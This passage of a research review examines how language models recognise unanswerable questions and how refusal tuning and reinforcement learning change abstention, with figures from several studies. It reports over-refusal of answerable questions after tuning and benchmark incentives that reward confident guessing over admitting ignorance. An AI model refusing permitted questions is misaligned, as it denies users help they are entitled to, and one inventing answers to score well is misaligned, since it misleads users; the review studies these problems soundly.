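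Many associated hallucinations could arise because a model recognizes a name but can't retrieve the fact in question. For example, it can recognize Obama without being able to retrieve his birthplace, and a signal based on his name alone can't distinguish a question about his birthplace from one about his wife. A small follow-up, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, gives another example. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and interventions on its features also worked on this false belief.

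Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for a separate signal that depends on the whole question. In the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, they measured activity just before the answer, leaving out questions the model refused. One feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report of a fire whose cause was under investigation. So the model appears to represent "unknown" as a general idea, but the feature is a fairly weak predictor of the model's mistakes.

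### When a passage lacks the answer

Some questions come with a passage that may or may not contain the answer, as in SQuAD 2.0. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a single direction in a model's internal activity that separates the two cases. Their method has four steps:

1. Average the model's activity over answerable questions and over unanswerable ones, and subtract the first average from the second. Doing this at each layer, for several positions after the question, gives a set of candidate directions.
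2. Add each candidate to the model's activity on other questions, and keep the one that most increases the probability of "un", the start of "unanswerable".
3. Score a new question by how far its activity points in this direction (the dot product of the two vectors).
4. Label the question unanswerable if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on validation data.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions, RepLiQA (documents written for the data set, so that models can't rely on memory) and MuSiQue (questions that require several steps). When the direction came from the same data set it was tested on, F1 scores ranged from 75.9% to 96.4%. A classifier trained on the same kind of activity did slightly better.

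The direction transferred better to other data sets. The table gives average F1 scores in percent. The averages for other data sets are calculated from the twelve combinations that Lavi and colleagues report for each model.

| Method | Llama, same data set | Llama, other data sets | Gemma, same data set | Gemma, other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 86.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 68.6 |
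| Direction, original threshold | 83.7 | 69.0 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Direction, new threshold | 83.7 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 79.2 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing a new threshold with labelled questions from the test data set. Lavi and colleagues did not do this for the classifier, so the fair comparison is between the first two rows, where the direction leads by only three or four points. The last row still shows that the direction transfers well to other data sets, though the threshold often does not. With Llama, a direction and threshold from MuSiQue caught only 18.5% of the unanswerable SQuAD questions, but the same direction with a new threshold caught 78.1%.

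This matters for refusal tuning because a model that writes "I don't know" has its threshold for refusing built into its weights. It could rank new questions accurately by how likely they are to be unanswerable and still refuse far too many or too few of them.

The results were weaker when questions came without a passage. On SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions include matters of opinion and open scientific problems, F1 was 71% to 79% with a new threshold. On CREPE, a set of forum questions, some of which rest on false premises, F1 was only 59% to 62%.

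Adding the direction at full strength made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95% of answerable ones. The direction therefore controls whether the model abstains, as one would expect, since it was chosen for its effect on the word "unanswerable". The experiments are good evidence that a model can detect missing information in a text it has just processed, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a missing fact in its own memory, since it then has no passage to search.

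### Judging an answer after giving it

A model can also learn to estimate whether an answer is correct when its input includes the answer. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had versions of Llama 2 and Mistral answer questions, graded the answers, and fine-tuned the models to predict the grades. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat simpler methods such as asking the model how confident it was, and the benefit of adding more data shrank after about 5,000.

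The estimates transferred fairly well. They were about as good in social science as in other subjects, even though the training data contained almost no social science. Models trained on open questions could judge multiple-choice answers, and the reverse also worked, though with more difficulty. The models also assigned lower confidence to answers when a SelfAware question was unanswerable. A probe that left the model unchanged transferred less well from multiple-choice to open questions, so fine-tuning seems to make useful information easier to extract.

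A model might produce these estimates by judging whether the answer fits the question, or just by learning that questions on certain topics often get wrong answers. To separate the two, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original grades, so that only the question could help predict the grade. A model trained this way did about as well as a probe on an unchanged model, but clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. Topic and difficulty therefore explain a good part of the performance, but not all of it.

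The remainder may not come from self-knowledge either. After training, Mistral 7B was better at predicting Llama 2 7B's errors than Llama 2 7B was. Mistral has no access to what Llama 2 has learned, so it must have used the difficulty of the questions or its own knowledge of the answers. This agrees with how well Llama 2, when trained on Mistral's labels, learned to separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

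One model can check the answers of several others, which is convenient in practice. This also means that an estimate can transfer to new subjects without measuring the limits of a particular model's knowledge. The estimate requires a finished answer, so it can't by itself trigger a refusal before the model starts writing.

### Recognizing a flaw and answering anyway

A model may have a usable signal and still not act on it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues tested five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, on 1,000 mathematics problems with a flaw, such as a missing quantity. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

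The weakest model, a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, abstained on 18% of the problems, and the best, Qwen3 14B, abstained on 52%. In some of the failures, the model invented an answer. In most of the others, it kept reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after noting that information was missing.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an answer. Depending on the model, between 53% and 85% of the attempts that had run out of tokens produced a correct abstention at one of these points, compared with between 19% and 47% of those that had ended in an invented answer.

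They also asked the models at each interruption to explain why the problem was unanswerable. In at least 80% of the failed attempts, and usually well over 90%, the model explained it correctly. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the request itself told the model that there was a flaw, which may have made the flaw easier to find.

Probes provide evidence that doesn't rely on such a hint. Liu and colleagues trained a probe for each model on its activity while it reasoned about answerable and unanswerable versions of problems from the same collection. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time. Part of this improvement may come from what the model had already written, since reasoning that mentions a missing quantity should be easy to classify.

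They then used the probes to intervene. When a probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the program inserted a strict instruction not to make assumptions and ended the reasoning. The table gives results on a separate test with 284 problems of each kind.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained, before and after | Answerable: correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 16.9%, 60.9% | 62.0%, 60.9% |
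| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21.1%, 73.9% | 69.7%, 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37.0%, 74.3% | 70.4%, 68.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2%, 75.3% | 60.9%, 61.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2%, 78.2% | 66.6%, 65.0% |

The models abstained far more often and lost few correct answers, so the signal was useful. It also worked better than relying on what the models wrote. When the program intervened only after an interrupted model had replied "I don't know", R1-Distill-Qwen 7B abstained on 41.6% of the flawed problems, compared with 73.9% when the program used the signal. For Qwen3 8B the difference was smaller (67.3% against 75.3%).

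The method needed the instruction. When the program ended the reasoning early without it, invented answers from R1-Distill-Qwen 7B rose from 25% to 35%. Cutting a model off makes it answer, and without the instruction that answer was often a guess.

These problems are more like passages that lack an answer than like obscure facts, because the flaw is in the text and a model can find it by working through the steps. A model trying to recall where a minor engraver died has no such steps to check.

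### How refusals overlap inside the model

Even when a model refuses, its internal activity may reveal little about why. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, published in September 2026, compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on grounds of safety or privacy. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four similar questions. In each set, one question concerned something invented or unsupported, another asked for something harmful or private, and each of these two had a matching question that the model should answer. They kept a set only if all six models tested behaved as intended on all four questions.

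For each kind of refusal, subtracting the model's average activity on the matching questions from its average activity on the refused ones gave a direction. In the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, an angle of about 38 to 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart.

The overlap was asymmetric. A probe trained to detect safety refusals was right 80% to 86% of the time on the knowledge questions, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that safety refusals depend more on what the two kinds of refusal have in common.

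A detector of "ignorance" trained on questions that a model refuses may therefore partly detect the refusal itself. This is especially likely here because the models already refused every question selected for the knowledge group. The study contains no questions that a model answered wrongly when it should have refused, which are the ones refusal tuning is meant to change.

The reasons for refusing became distinct mainly in the last layers. The shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the knowledge-refusal and safety-refusal directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". When the researchers added the part specific to knowledge refusals to a model's activity, its replies tended to cite missing information. Adding the part specific to safety refusals tended to make them cite safety. Adding either full direction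 generally made the models refuse more of the harmless matching questions, with the largest effect in Llama.

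## Whether learned refusal carries over to new kinds of question

A model tuned to refuse quiz questions it can't answer may also start refusing questions with false premises or mathematics problems with missing information. This alone is weak evidence that it has learned to recognize what it doesn't know, because a model that had only become more likely to refuse questions in general would do the same. A test of transfer has to check which questions the tuned model refuses as well as how many.

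### What a fair test needs

Suppose a developer tunes a model on obscure quiz questions, then gives it 100 unanswerable questions of a new kind. The model refuses 95 of them, and the developer reports a refusal rate of 95%. The developer then tries 100 answerable questions on the same subjects, 75 of which the model got right before tuning. The model refuses 60 of the 100, including 40 of those 75. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 40/75, or 53%, which the first test could not measure because it included no answerable questions. The F1 score for refusals across both sets is 75%, compared with 67% for a model that refuses all 200 questions.

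A test of whether learned refusal carries over needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones, and the two sets should match in subject, style and length. Otherwise the model can tell them apart by their form. R-Tuning's tests on unanswerable questions included no answerable ones, whereas the UnknownBench test that Becker and colleagues used has equal numbers of each.

The test also needs questions that the model cannot answer for a reason that was absent from training. If the model was trained on questions about facts it lacked, the test might use questions with false premises or questions that nobody can answer. New questions from the same quiz collection can only show that refusal carries over to other questions of the same kind.

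A third requirement is to vary the wording and the prompt without changing the model's knowledge. The tester can paraphrase the questions, remove the sentence that permits "I don't know", or add an irrelevant document. These changes should affect which questions the model refuses only if it has learned a surface pattern.

Finally, the labels should come from the tested model's own answers. Otherwise, the example's 20 refusals on answerable questions that the model used to get wrong would count as mistakes.

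### Measuring which questions a model refuses

A developer can raise a model's refusal rate just by writing a stricter prompt, without improving its choice of questions to refuse. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, proposed a measure that is meant to ignore such changes:

Refusal Index = Spearman correlation between rᵢ and wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the probability that the model refuses question i when it is allowed to, and wᵢ is the probability that it gets the question wrong when it has to answer. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the values. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals and errors are unrelated.

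One run through the questions doesn't reveal these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation in four steps:

1. The model receives every question with permission to refuse.
2. It receives the refused questions again, this time with an instruction to always answer.
3. The tester counts the questions that fall into each combination of refused or answered, and right or wrong.
4. A statistical model treats each refusal as a hidden score that has crossed a threshold, and each error in the same way. It assumes that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution and finds the correlation ρ that best reproduces the counts. The index is then (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

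Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions. When it is made to answer those 50, it gets 35 wrong, and it gets 15 of the other 50 wrong. These counts give a ρ of 0.59 and an index of 0.57. A model that refused 50 questions at random would refuse about 25 of the 50 it gets wrong, for an index of 0, and one that refused perfectly would refuse all 50, for an index of 1.

If a stricter prompt makes the same model refuse 80 questions, with ρ unchanged, it answers 20 and gets about 17 right. Accuracy among answered questions rises from 70% to 83%, but the number of correct answers falls from 35 to about 17. The index stays at 0.57 because the model ranks the questions as well as before, so the higher accuracy doesn't reflect better judgment.

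Real models behaved roughly like this one. Pan and colleagues tested five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard even for strong models, using four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. On average, the standard deviation of the refusal rate across prompts was 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the index. The index was less stable for Gemma 3 12B, at 23%. Asking a model to be cautious therefore changed how often it refused much more than which questions it was more likely to refuse.

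Across 16 models, the index was not strongly related to size, accuracy or refusal rate. Accuracy on SimpleQA explained only about 24% of the variation between models. The developer seemed to matter more. Both Claude models and most Qwen models scored higher than their accuracy would predict, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored lower. This is tentative because there were so few models from each developer. Size did help in an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave 5.8 points more truthful replies after refusal tuning than the 7-billion-parameter version. But truthful replies include correct answers, so the larger model could have gained simply by answering more questions correctly.

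Results on the index also give some reason to doubt that models have a single, general ability to refuse well. Pan and colleagues ranked models by the index in eight settings, and the rankings agreed only moderately, so a model that chose its refusals well on one data set did not reliably do so on another. Kendall's W, which is 1 for perfect agreement and would be about 0.25 here by chance, was 0.47 for the index and 0.87 for accuracy. The index does measure something separate from accuracy and refusal rate, because its level of agreement, unlike that of the other measures, held after they removed the effects of both.

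These were off-the-shelf models, so the results don't measure what refusal tuning adds. The index alone also can't distinguish between the two accounts of what a tuned model has learned. A model that refused every question containing an obscure name might score quite well, because models tend to get such questions wrong.

### Taking away the instruction

The largest failure to transfer came from a change in the prompt. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts omitted this instruction, the model's accuracy on such questions fell to zero. The researchers concluded that its ability to refuse depended heavily on the instruction, and they advise developers to include one in the system prompt, the standing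 text that precedes a user's messages.

How much this shows about generalization depends on what the model learned from the half without the instruction. The study's general rule for short questions gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. The researchers don't say whether refusals earned the same reward without the instruction, or whether that half contained any unanswerable questions.

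If the half of the training data without the instruction contained only answerable questions, or rewarded only answers, then training taught the model to refuse only when the prompt allows it. If refusals earned a reward in both halves, the model may have lacked practice at refusing without the instruction. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the replies a model produces, so a model that never wrote "I don't know" without the instruction would never have been rewarded for it.

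In either case, the model could still be good at recognizing questions it can't answer, but use that ability only when the prompt mentions refusal. The experiment shows that a refusal habit can depend entirely on one sentence, but not whether the model learned a boundary or memorized a pattern. A better version would put unanswerable questions in both halves, reward refusals equally in each, and include some example refusals without the instruction as a starting point for the model.

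A model can learn to refuse without a special prompt if its training examples lack one too. In their supervised fine-tuning, Cheng and colleagues used only the question as the input and a refusal as the target for each question the model did not know. The tuned model refused to answer most of its unknown questions.

The main results of the reinforcement learning study are more favourable. Its training data included TriviaQA and mathematics problems but not SimpleQA. After training, Xiaomi's MiMo 7B answered 12.4% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, down from 51.1%, and still answered 1.9% correctly. Qwen3 4B went from 70.6% wrong to 5.0%, but its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 0.7%. If Qwen had dropped answers at random, only about 0.2% would have remained correct, so both models' refusals were better targeted than chance. These results are consistent with a learned boundary between what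 the models know and don't know, but also with a habit of refusing questions that look obscure, since SimpleQA tests the same kind of ignorance as TriviaQA with harder questions.

### Adding documents that don't help

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. If the search finds nothing useful, a model that knows the answer should ignore the documents and answer from memory. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* tested Qwen2.5 7B, with and without R-Tuning, by giving it ten irrelevant documents. The researchers used the model's sampled answers to decide which questions it knew.

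The table gives refusal rates for known and unknown questions. The rates for unknown questions are calculated from other figures in the study. The last row is for a model fine-tuned with irrelevant documents in the prompt, where the target was the correct answer for known questions and a refusal for unknown ones.

| Training | Documents in the test prompt | Unknown questions refused | Known questions refused |
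|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | None | 28% | 10.5% |
| None | Ten irrelevant | 37% | 35.5% |
| R-Tuning | Ten irrelevant | 76% | 67.8% |
| Tuning with irrelevant documents | Ten irrelevant | 58% | 27.0% |

With irrelevant documents in the prompt, the R-Tuned model refused two thirds of the questions it knew, and it refused unknown questions only slightly more often. Its Refusal Index, calculated from these counts, was 0.38 without documents and 0.14 with them, so it lost most of its selectivity. The untuned model lost even more. Without documents it refused rarely, and only when it didn't know the answer, but with irrelevant documents its index was 0.03. R-Tuning therefore made refusals more common but less selective without documents, and slightly more selective with irrelevant ones.

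The model's refusals when given irrelevant documents are weaker evidence for the pattern account than they first appear. Such documents don't erase anything from the model's memory, so a model that followed its own knowledge might be expected to go on answering. But they also made the model worse at answering. The untuned model answered 40% of all the questions correctly without the documents and only 11% with them. The study's labels described what the model could do without documents, so it would now have got many of the "known" questions wrong, and refusing those was reasonable.

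However, another version of the model, fine-tuned to answer every question from a mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents, still got 43% right when all ten documents were irrelevant. The R-Tuned model apparently had the knowledge too, but the irrelevant documents interfered with its use. To test whether its refusals matched what it could answer with those documents in the prompt, the researchers would have had to make it answer the refused questions with the same documents, as in the second pass of the Refusal Index.

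Training with irrelevant documents improved the model's refusals when the documents were unhelpful, but it also made the model more likely to refuse when one of the ten documents contained the answer. In that case, it refused 17.1% of known questions, compared with 6.6% for the R-Tuned model.

Pan and colleagues found a similar weakness in models without refusal tuning. The average Refusal Index of five models was 0.48 on questions they had to answer from memory. The average fell to 0.32 when the researchers mixed in questions whose documents lacked the answer, and to 0.24 when they mixed in questions whose documents contradicted each other.

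### From one kind of ignorance to another

Researchers have claimed since the early work on refusal tuning that refusal carries over to new material. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on TriviaQA in 2024 and reported that it also performed well on test sets from other sources. Later researchers have been less optimistic. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention is hard to extend to new subjects and model settings through instruction tuning, and that fine-tuning can even weaken it.

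Models may need little training to refuse questions about invented things, which are a popular test. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a test with 1,000 questions about artificial entities, which the data set's makers had created by altering the attributes of real ones. A model with refusal tuning refused 96.6% of the questions. A model that was only prompted to say when it didn't know refused 90.3%, so tuning can account for only about six percentage points.

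#### From flawed mathematics to unknown facts

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found a much larger change in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained models on competition mathematics, replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini made these versions by, for example, deleting a necessary condition. A model earned a point for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one.

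They then tested refusals on the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located, and on flawed word problems from UMWP, a human-labeled collection. They also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of ordinary school word problems. Each cell gives the result of training without the unanswerable problems, followed by the result of training with them.

| Model | Unanswerable facts refused | Flawed word problems refused | Ordinary word problems solved |
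|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1%, 94% | 1%, 81% | 90%, 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 9%, 99% | 8%, 85% | 90%, 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1%, 70% | 0%, 79% | 83%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 16%, 35% | 0%, 4% | 80%, 80% |

Within mathematics, these results are good evidence that the larger models learned to choose which problems to refuse. Qwen2.5 7B refused 81% of the flawed word problems. It solved 88% of the ordinary ones, so it can't have refused more than 12% of them. The two sets are not perfectly matched, because they come from different collections. But the models can't have recognized the flawed problems by o3-mini's style, because o3-mini did not write the test.

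The results on facts are harder to interpret because Shi and colleagues, as in R-Tuning's tests, used only the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's 99% could therefore come from refusing almost every factual question. The training data included no factual questions for the models to answer, so nothing in it discouraged them from refusing factual questions in general. When Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about recent events, they had to add an equal number of answerable questions about dated events to stop refusals from spreading to quiz questions.

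The researchers also added the instruction "If you don't know the answer, reply with 'I don't know'" to every question in their unanswerable set. The models could have learned to follow this instruction more often, which would raise refusals on any subject when the prompt included it. The results could therefore reflect a general sense of which questions can't be answered, a general willingness to refuse, or a response to this instruction.

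The smallest model hardly learned to refuse flawed mathematics problems, yet its refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions rose from 16% to 35%. At least part of that rise must have come from something other than a skill learned on mathematics.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports further gains from reinforcement learning in a 3-billion-parameter model. The model refused more unanswerable questions on SelfAware and Abstain-QA, two benchmarks absent from training, and had the best refusal results on SelfAware of all the models compared. These gains also need to be checked against how often the model refuses answerable questions.

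#### From questions about time to other questions

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of refusal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on questions about facts that change over time, and each question came with a long passage. One question asks who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. The right reply is "No Answer" because she had divorced in 1965.

They then tested the models on SQuAD 2.0, whose questions also come with a passage, and on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B before and after fine-tuning on the easier set of time questions:

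| Test | Unanswerable questions | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 1,531 | 193, then 1,062 | 19, then 330 |
| MMLU | 240 | 17, then 42 | 60, then 92 |
| HellaSwag | 240 | 7, then 33 | 44, then 134 |

On SQuAD, the model refused 69% of unanswerable questions, up from 13%. It correctly refused 869 more questions than before, but also wrongly refused 311 more answerable ones. On the multiple-choice tests, it still answered more than 80% of the unanswerable questions, and most of the questions it refused were answerable.

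Refusal thus carried over only where the task had a similar format. In both the time questions and SQuAD, the model has to check whether a passage supports an answer, and it could apply the same check to new passages about other subjects. That check isn't possible on a multiple-choice question without a passage. This is evidence that the model hadn't learned a general boundary between what it can and can't answer. It doesn't show that the model had merely memorized surface features, because comparing a question with a passage is a real, though narrower, skill.

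Training on the easier set reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's correct refusals on SQuAD from 1,266 to 1,052, according to Zhou and colleagues' figures. This contradicts their statement that models of both sizes consistently refused more unanswerable questions after that training. The smaller model's wrong refusals also fell, from 1,047 to 665, so it had mainly become less likely to refuse. After reinforcement learning on the same questions about time, it refused only 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions.

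The balance of the training data also had a strong effect. The model rarely abstained when 12.4% of the easier questions about time were unanswerable, but it abstained every time when Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%. The refusal rate on a new kind of question may therefore reflect the mix of training examples more than anything the model can detect in the question.

Even within one kind of ignorance, cases can vary too much for learned refusal to carry over. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about people it had learned little about. It then refused only 28% of the questions it had answered wrongly because of a strong association, about the same rate as for facts it had learned.

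#### From failed solutions to six kinds of unanswerable question

In the broadest test, *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (October 2026), Arora, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems without labelling any of them as unanswerable or too hard. The reward was highest for a correct answer, lower for "I don't know" and zero for a wrong answer, so the model's own successes and failures determined when refusing brought more reward. This meets the requirement for labels based on the model's own abilities, at least in training.

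Each prompt ended with a sentence that set the level of caution. The least cautious was an instruction always to attempt an answer, and the most cautious was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". The reward for refusing increased with the level of caution.

The researchers then gave the model 8,220 questions from the 20 data sets in AbstentionBench, of which 3,678 were unanswerable. The questions covered subjects such as medicine, history and moral dilemmas. The unanswerable ones lacked answers for six different reasons, including false premises, missing information and facts that nobody knows. The model had trained only on its failures in mathematics, so most of these subjects and reasons were new to it.

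As the prompts became more cautious, the average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 to 0.677. An ordinary chat version of Qwen3 4B scored 0.590. But frequent refusal raises F1 when so many questions are unanswerable. On the pooled questions, refusing a random half would score about 0.47, and refusing everything would score about 0.62. The most cautious setting scored only slightly higher than that, so much of the rise could have come from refusing more often. The effect of the caution sentence also varied widely by data set. Kirichenko and colleagues had likewise found that other models' abstention ranged from almost perfect on one data set to almost absent on another.

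The test prompts repeated the training instructions word for word, including the permission to reply "I don't know". The result therefore shows that the model still followed these instructions on new subjects, but not that it would refuse without them. The comparison with the chat version is also flawed, because the two models had different training from the start. Testing the original Qwen3 4B with the same cautious prompts would have shown how much the mathematics training added.

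AbstentionBench could also make the tuned model look worse than it is, because it counts a question as answerable if it has an answer, however difficult. The model had learned to refuse problems it was likely to get wrong, so when it sensibly refused a very hard science question, the benchmark counted an error. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this but kept the original labels. Making the model answer every question it had refused would show how many it could have answered correctly.

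## Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* gave a model partial reward for saying "I don't know" during mathematics training. Most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only correct answers, because a program can check them, so "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such incentives are a large part of why models still make up answers.

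### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with p = 1/365, scores higher on average than abstaining. If two models know the same things, but one abstains when unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses has the higher expected score, so developers who choose between versions of a model by such scores will tend to keep it. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

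This is an argument about incentives, and the paper doesn't test it by training models. Models also make up facts before anyone rewards them for answering. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that fits its pretraining text well will still make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on these, but rewarding only correct answers discourages abstention.

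Their remedy is to deduct points for mistakes and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions give a confidence target t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With a target of 50% a mistake costs 1 point, and with a target of 90% it costs 9. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) The rewards of +2, −3 and 0 that Kang and colleagues used amount to a target of 60%. Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream benchmarks to adopt such targets. A separate test for hallucination would do little, they argue, while all the other tests still reward guessing.

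### What reasoning training does to abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to measure how well models abstain in many different situations. It combines 20 data sets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which fall into six overlapping groups:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
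- The answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
- The context lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

A response counts as abstention if it says "I don't know", expresses uncertainty, or points out what is wrong with the question. A small language model classifies the responses, and it was right on 88% of a sample the researchers labelled by hand.

Model size made almost no difference to abstention. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. Reasoning training made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on unanswerable questions, on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, which the training had emphasized. When one of them, s1.1, had more tokens to reason with,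 its answers became more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

These two models learned to reason by imitating solutions that stronger models had written, so the 24% does not directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 provides better evidence, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, which used example conversations and preferences between responses. It fell after the third, which used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *Abstain-R1* reports a similar difference between two DeepSeek models. On a multiple-choice test, DeepSeek-V3 abstained on 31% of unanswerable questions, while DeepSeek-R1, which has the same pretrained base but far more reinforcement learning for reasoning, abstained on 9%.

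AbstentionBench's own tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their scores are evidence about training methods but provide little evidence of how often today's leading models abstain. The older models also had some ability to abstain that they didn't use by default, since a system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without significantly increasing the share of abstentions that were unnecessary.

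### Unanswerable problems as outliers

Mixing unanswerable problems into reinforcement learning is the closest counterpart of outlier exposure, because the developer adds a small share of examples from outside the normal task and gives them a different target. When Shi and colleagues made 10% of their competition problems unanswerable, three of four models learned to refuse about 80% of flawed word problems from another source. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the models much less likely to refuse such problems, an effect the researchers call the hallucination tax. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's refusal rate on the flawed word problems, for example, fell from 30% to 8%.

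Models refused unanswerable questions more often when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. With 1%, Qwen2.5 7B refused fewer than a fifth of the questions in three unanswerable test sets. With 10% it refused about 80%, and with 30% about 95%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, hardly learned to refuse flawed mathematics with 10%, but its average refusal rate reached about 90% with 30%. However, when half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy on answerable mathematics fell from about 55% to 45%.

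At 10%, the loss in accuracy was usually small. Three of the four models lost nothing on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the changes on two other hard sets ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 2. On problems from a 2023 contest, the losses were 3 to 10 points. The largest loss came from the smallest model, which refused only 1% of flawed competition problems, so extra refusals can't explain it. The contest set has only 40 problems, so chance may have contributed.

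When the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edited problems, about 87% met their standard, so roughly one in eight of the training outliers may have been solvable or obviously broken. The outliers that Xu, Ren and Jia generated for classifiers were faulty much more often.

With this reward, a model learns to look for flaws in a question, but not to admit that it can't solve an answerable one. The model gets one point for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability the model assigns to a problem having no answer, and p the probability that it would solve the problem if there is one. On average, answering earns (1 − q) × p and refusing earns q. If the model is certain that the problem is answerable, q is 0 and refusing earns nothing, so the model should guess, however hard the problem is.

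When the model is unsure whether a problem is sound, the problem's difficulty affects whether refusing is the better choice. If the model can solve 90% of sound problems like this one, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering only when q, the probability that the problem is unsound, is above 47%. If it can solve only 2%, the threshold falls to about 2%. A model could therefore learn to refuse very hard problems even when it has little reason to think they are unsound.

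### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

A bare "I don't know" gives the user no help in fixing a faulty question. *Abstain-R1* describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to explain the fault as well, in two stages of training:

1. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on about 4,600 examples from twelve of AbstentionBench's data sets. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the target responses. For unanswerable questions, these say "I don't know" and then name what is missing or ask for it.
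2. They continued with reinforcement learning on Shi and colleagues' mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On answerable problems, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. On unanswerable ones, "I don't know" earned 0.3, or 1 if the model also explained the fault correctly.

One problem gives an equation for x and requires the value of x² + y, but doesn't define y. A response that abstains earns 1 if it asks what y stands for, but only 0.3 if it asks whether x has only one solution. A small language model, the verifier, decides which reward applies by comparing the response's question with a reference written in advance.

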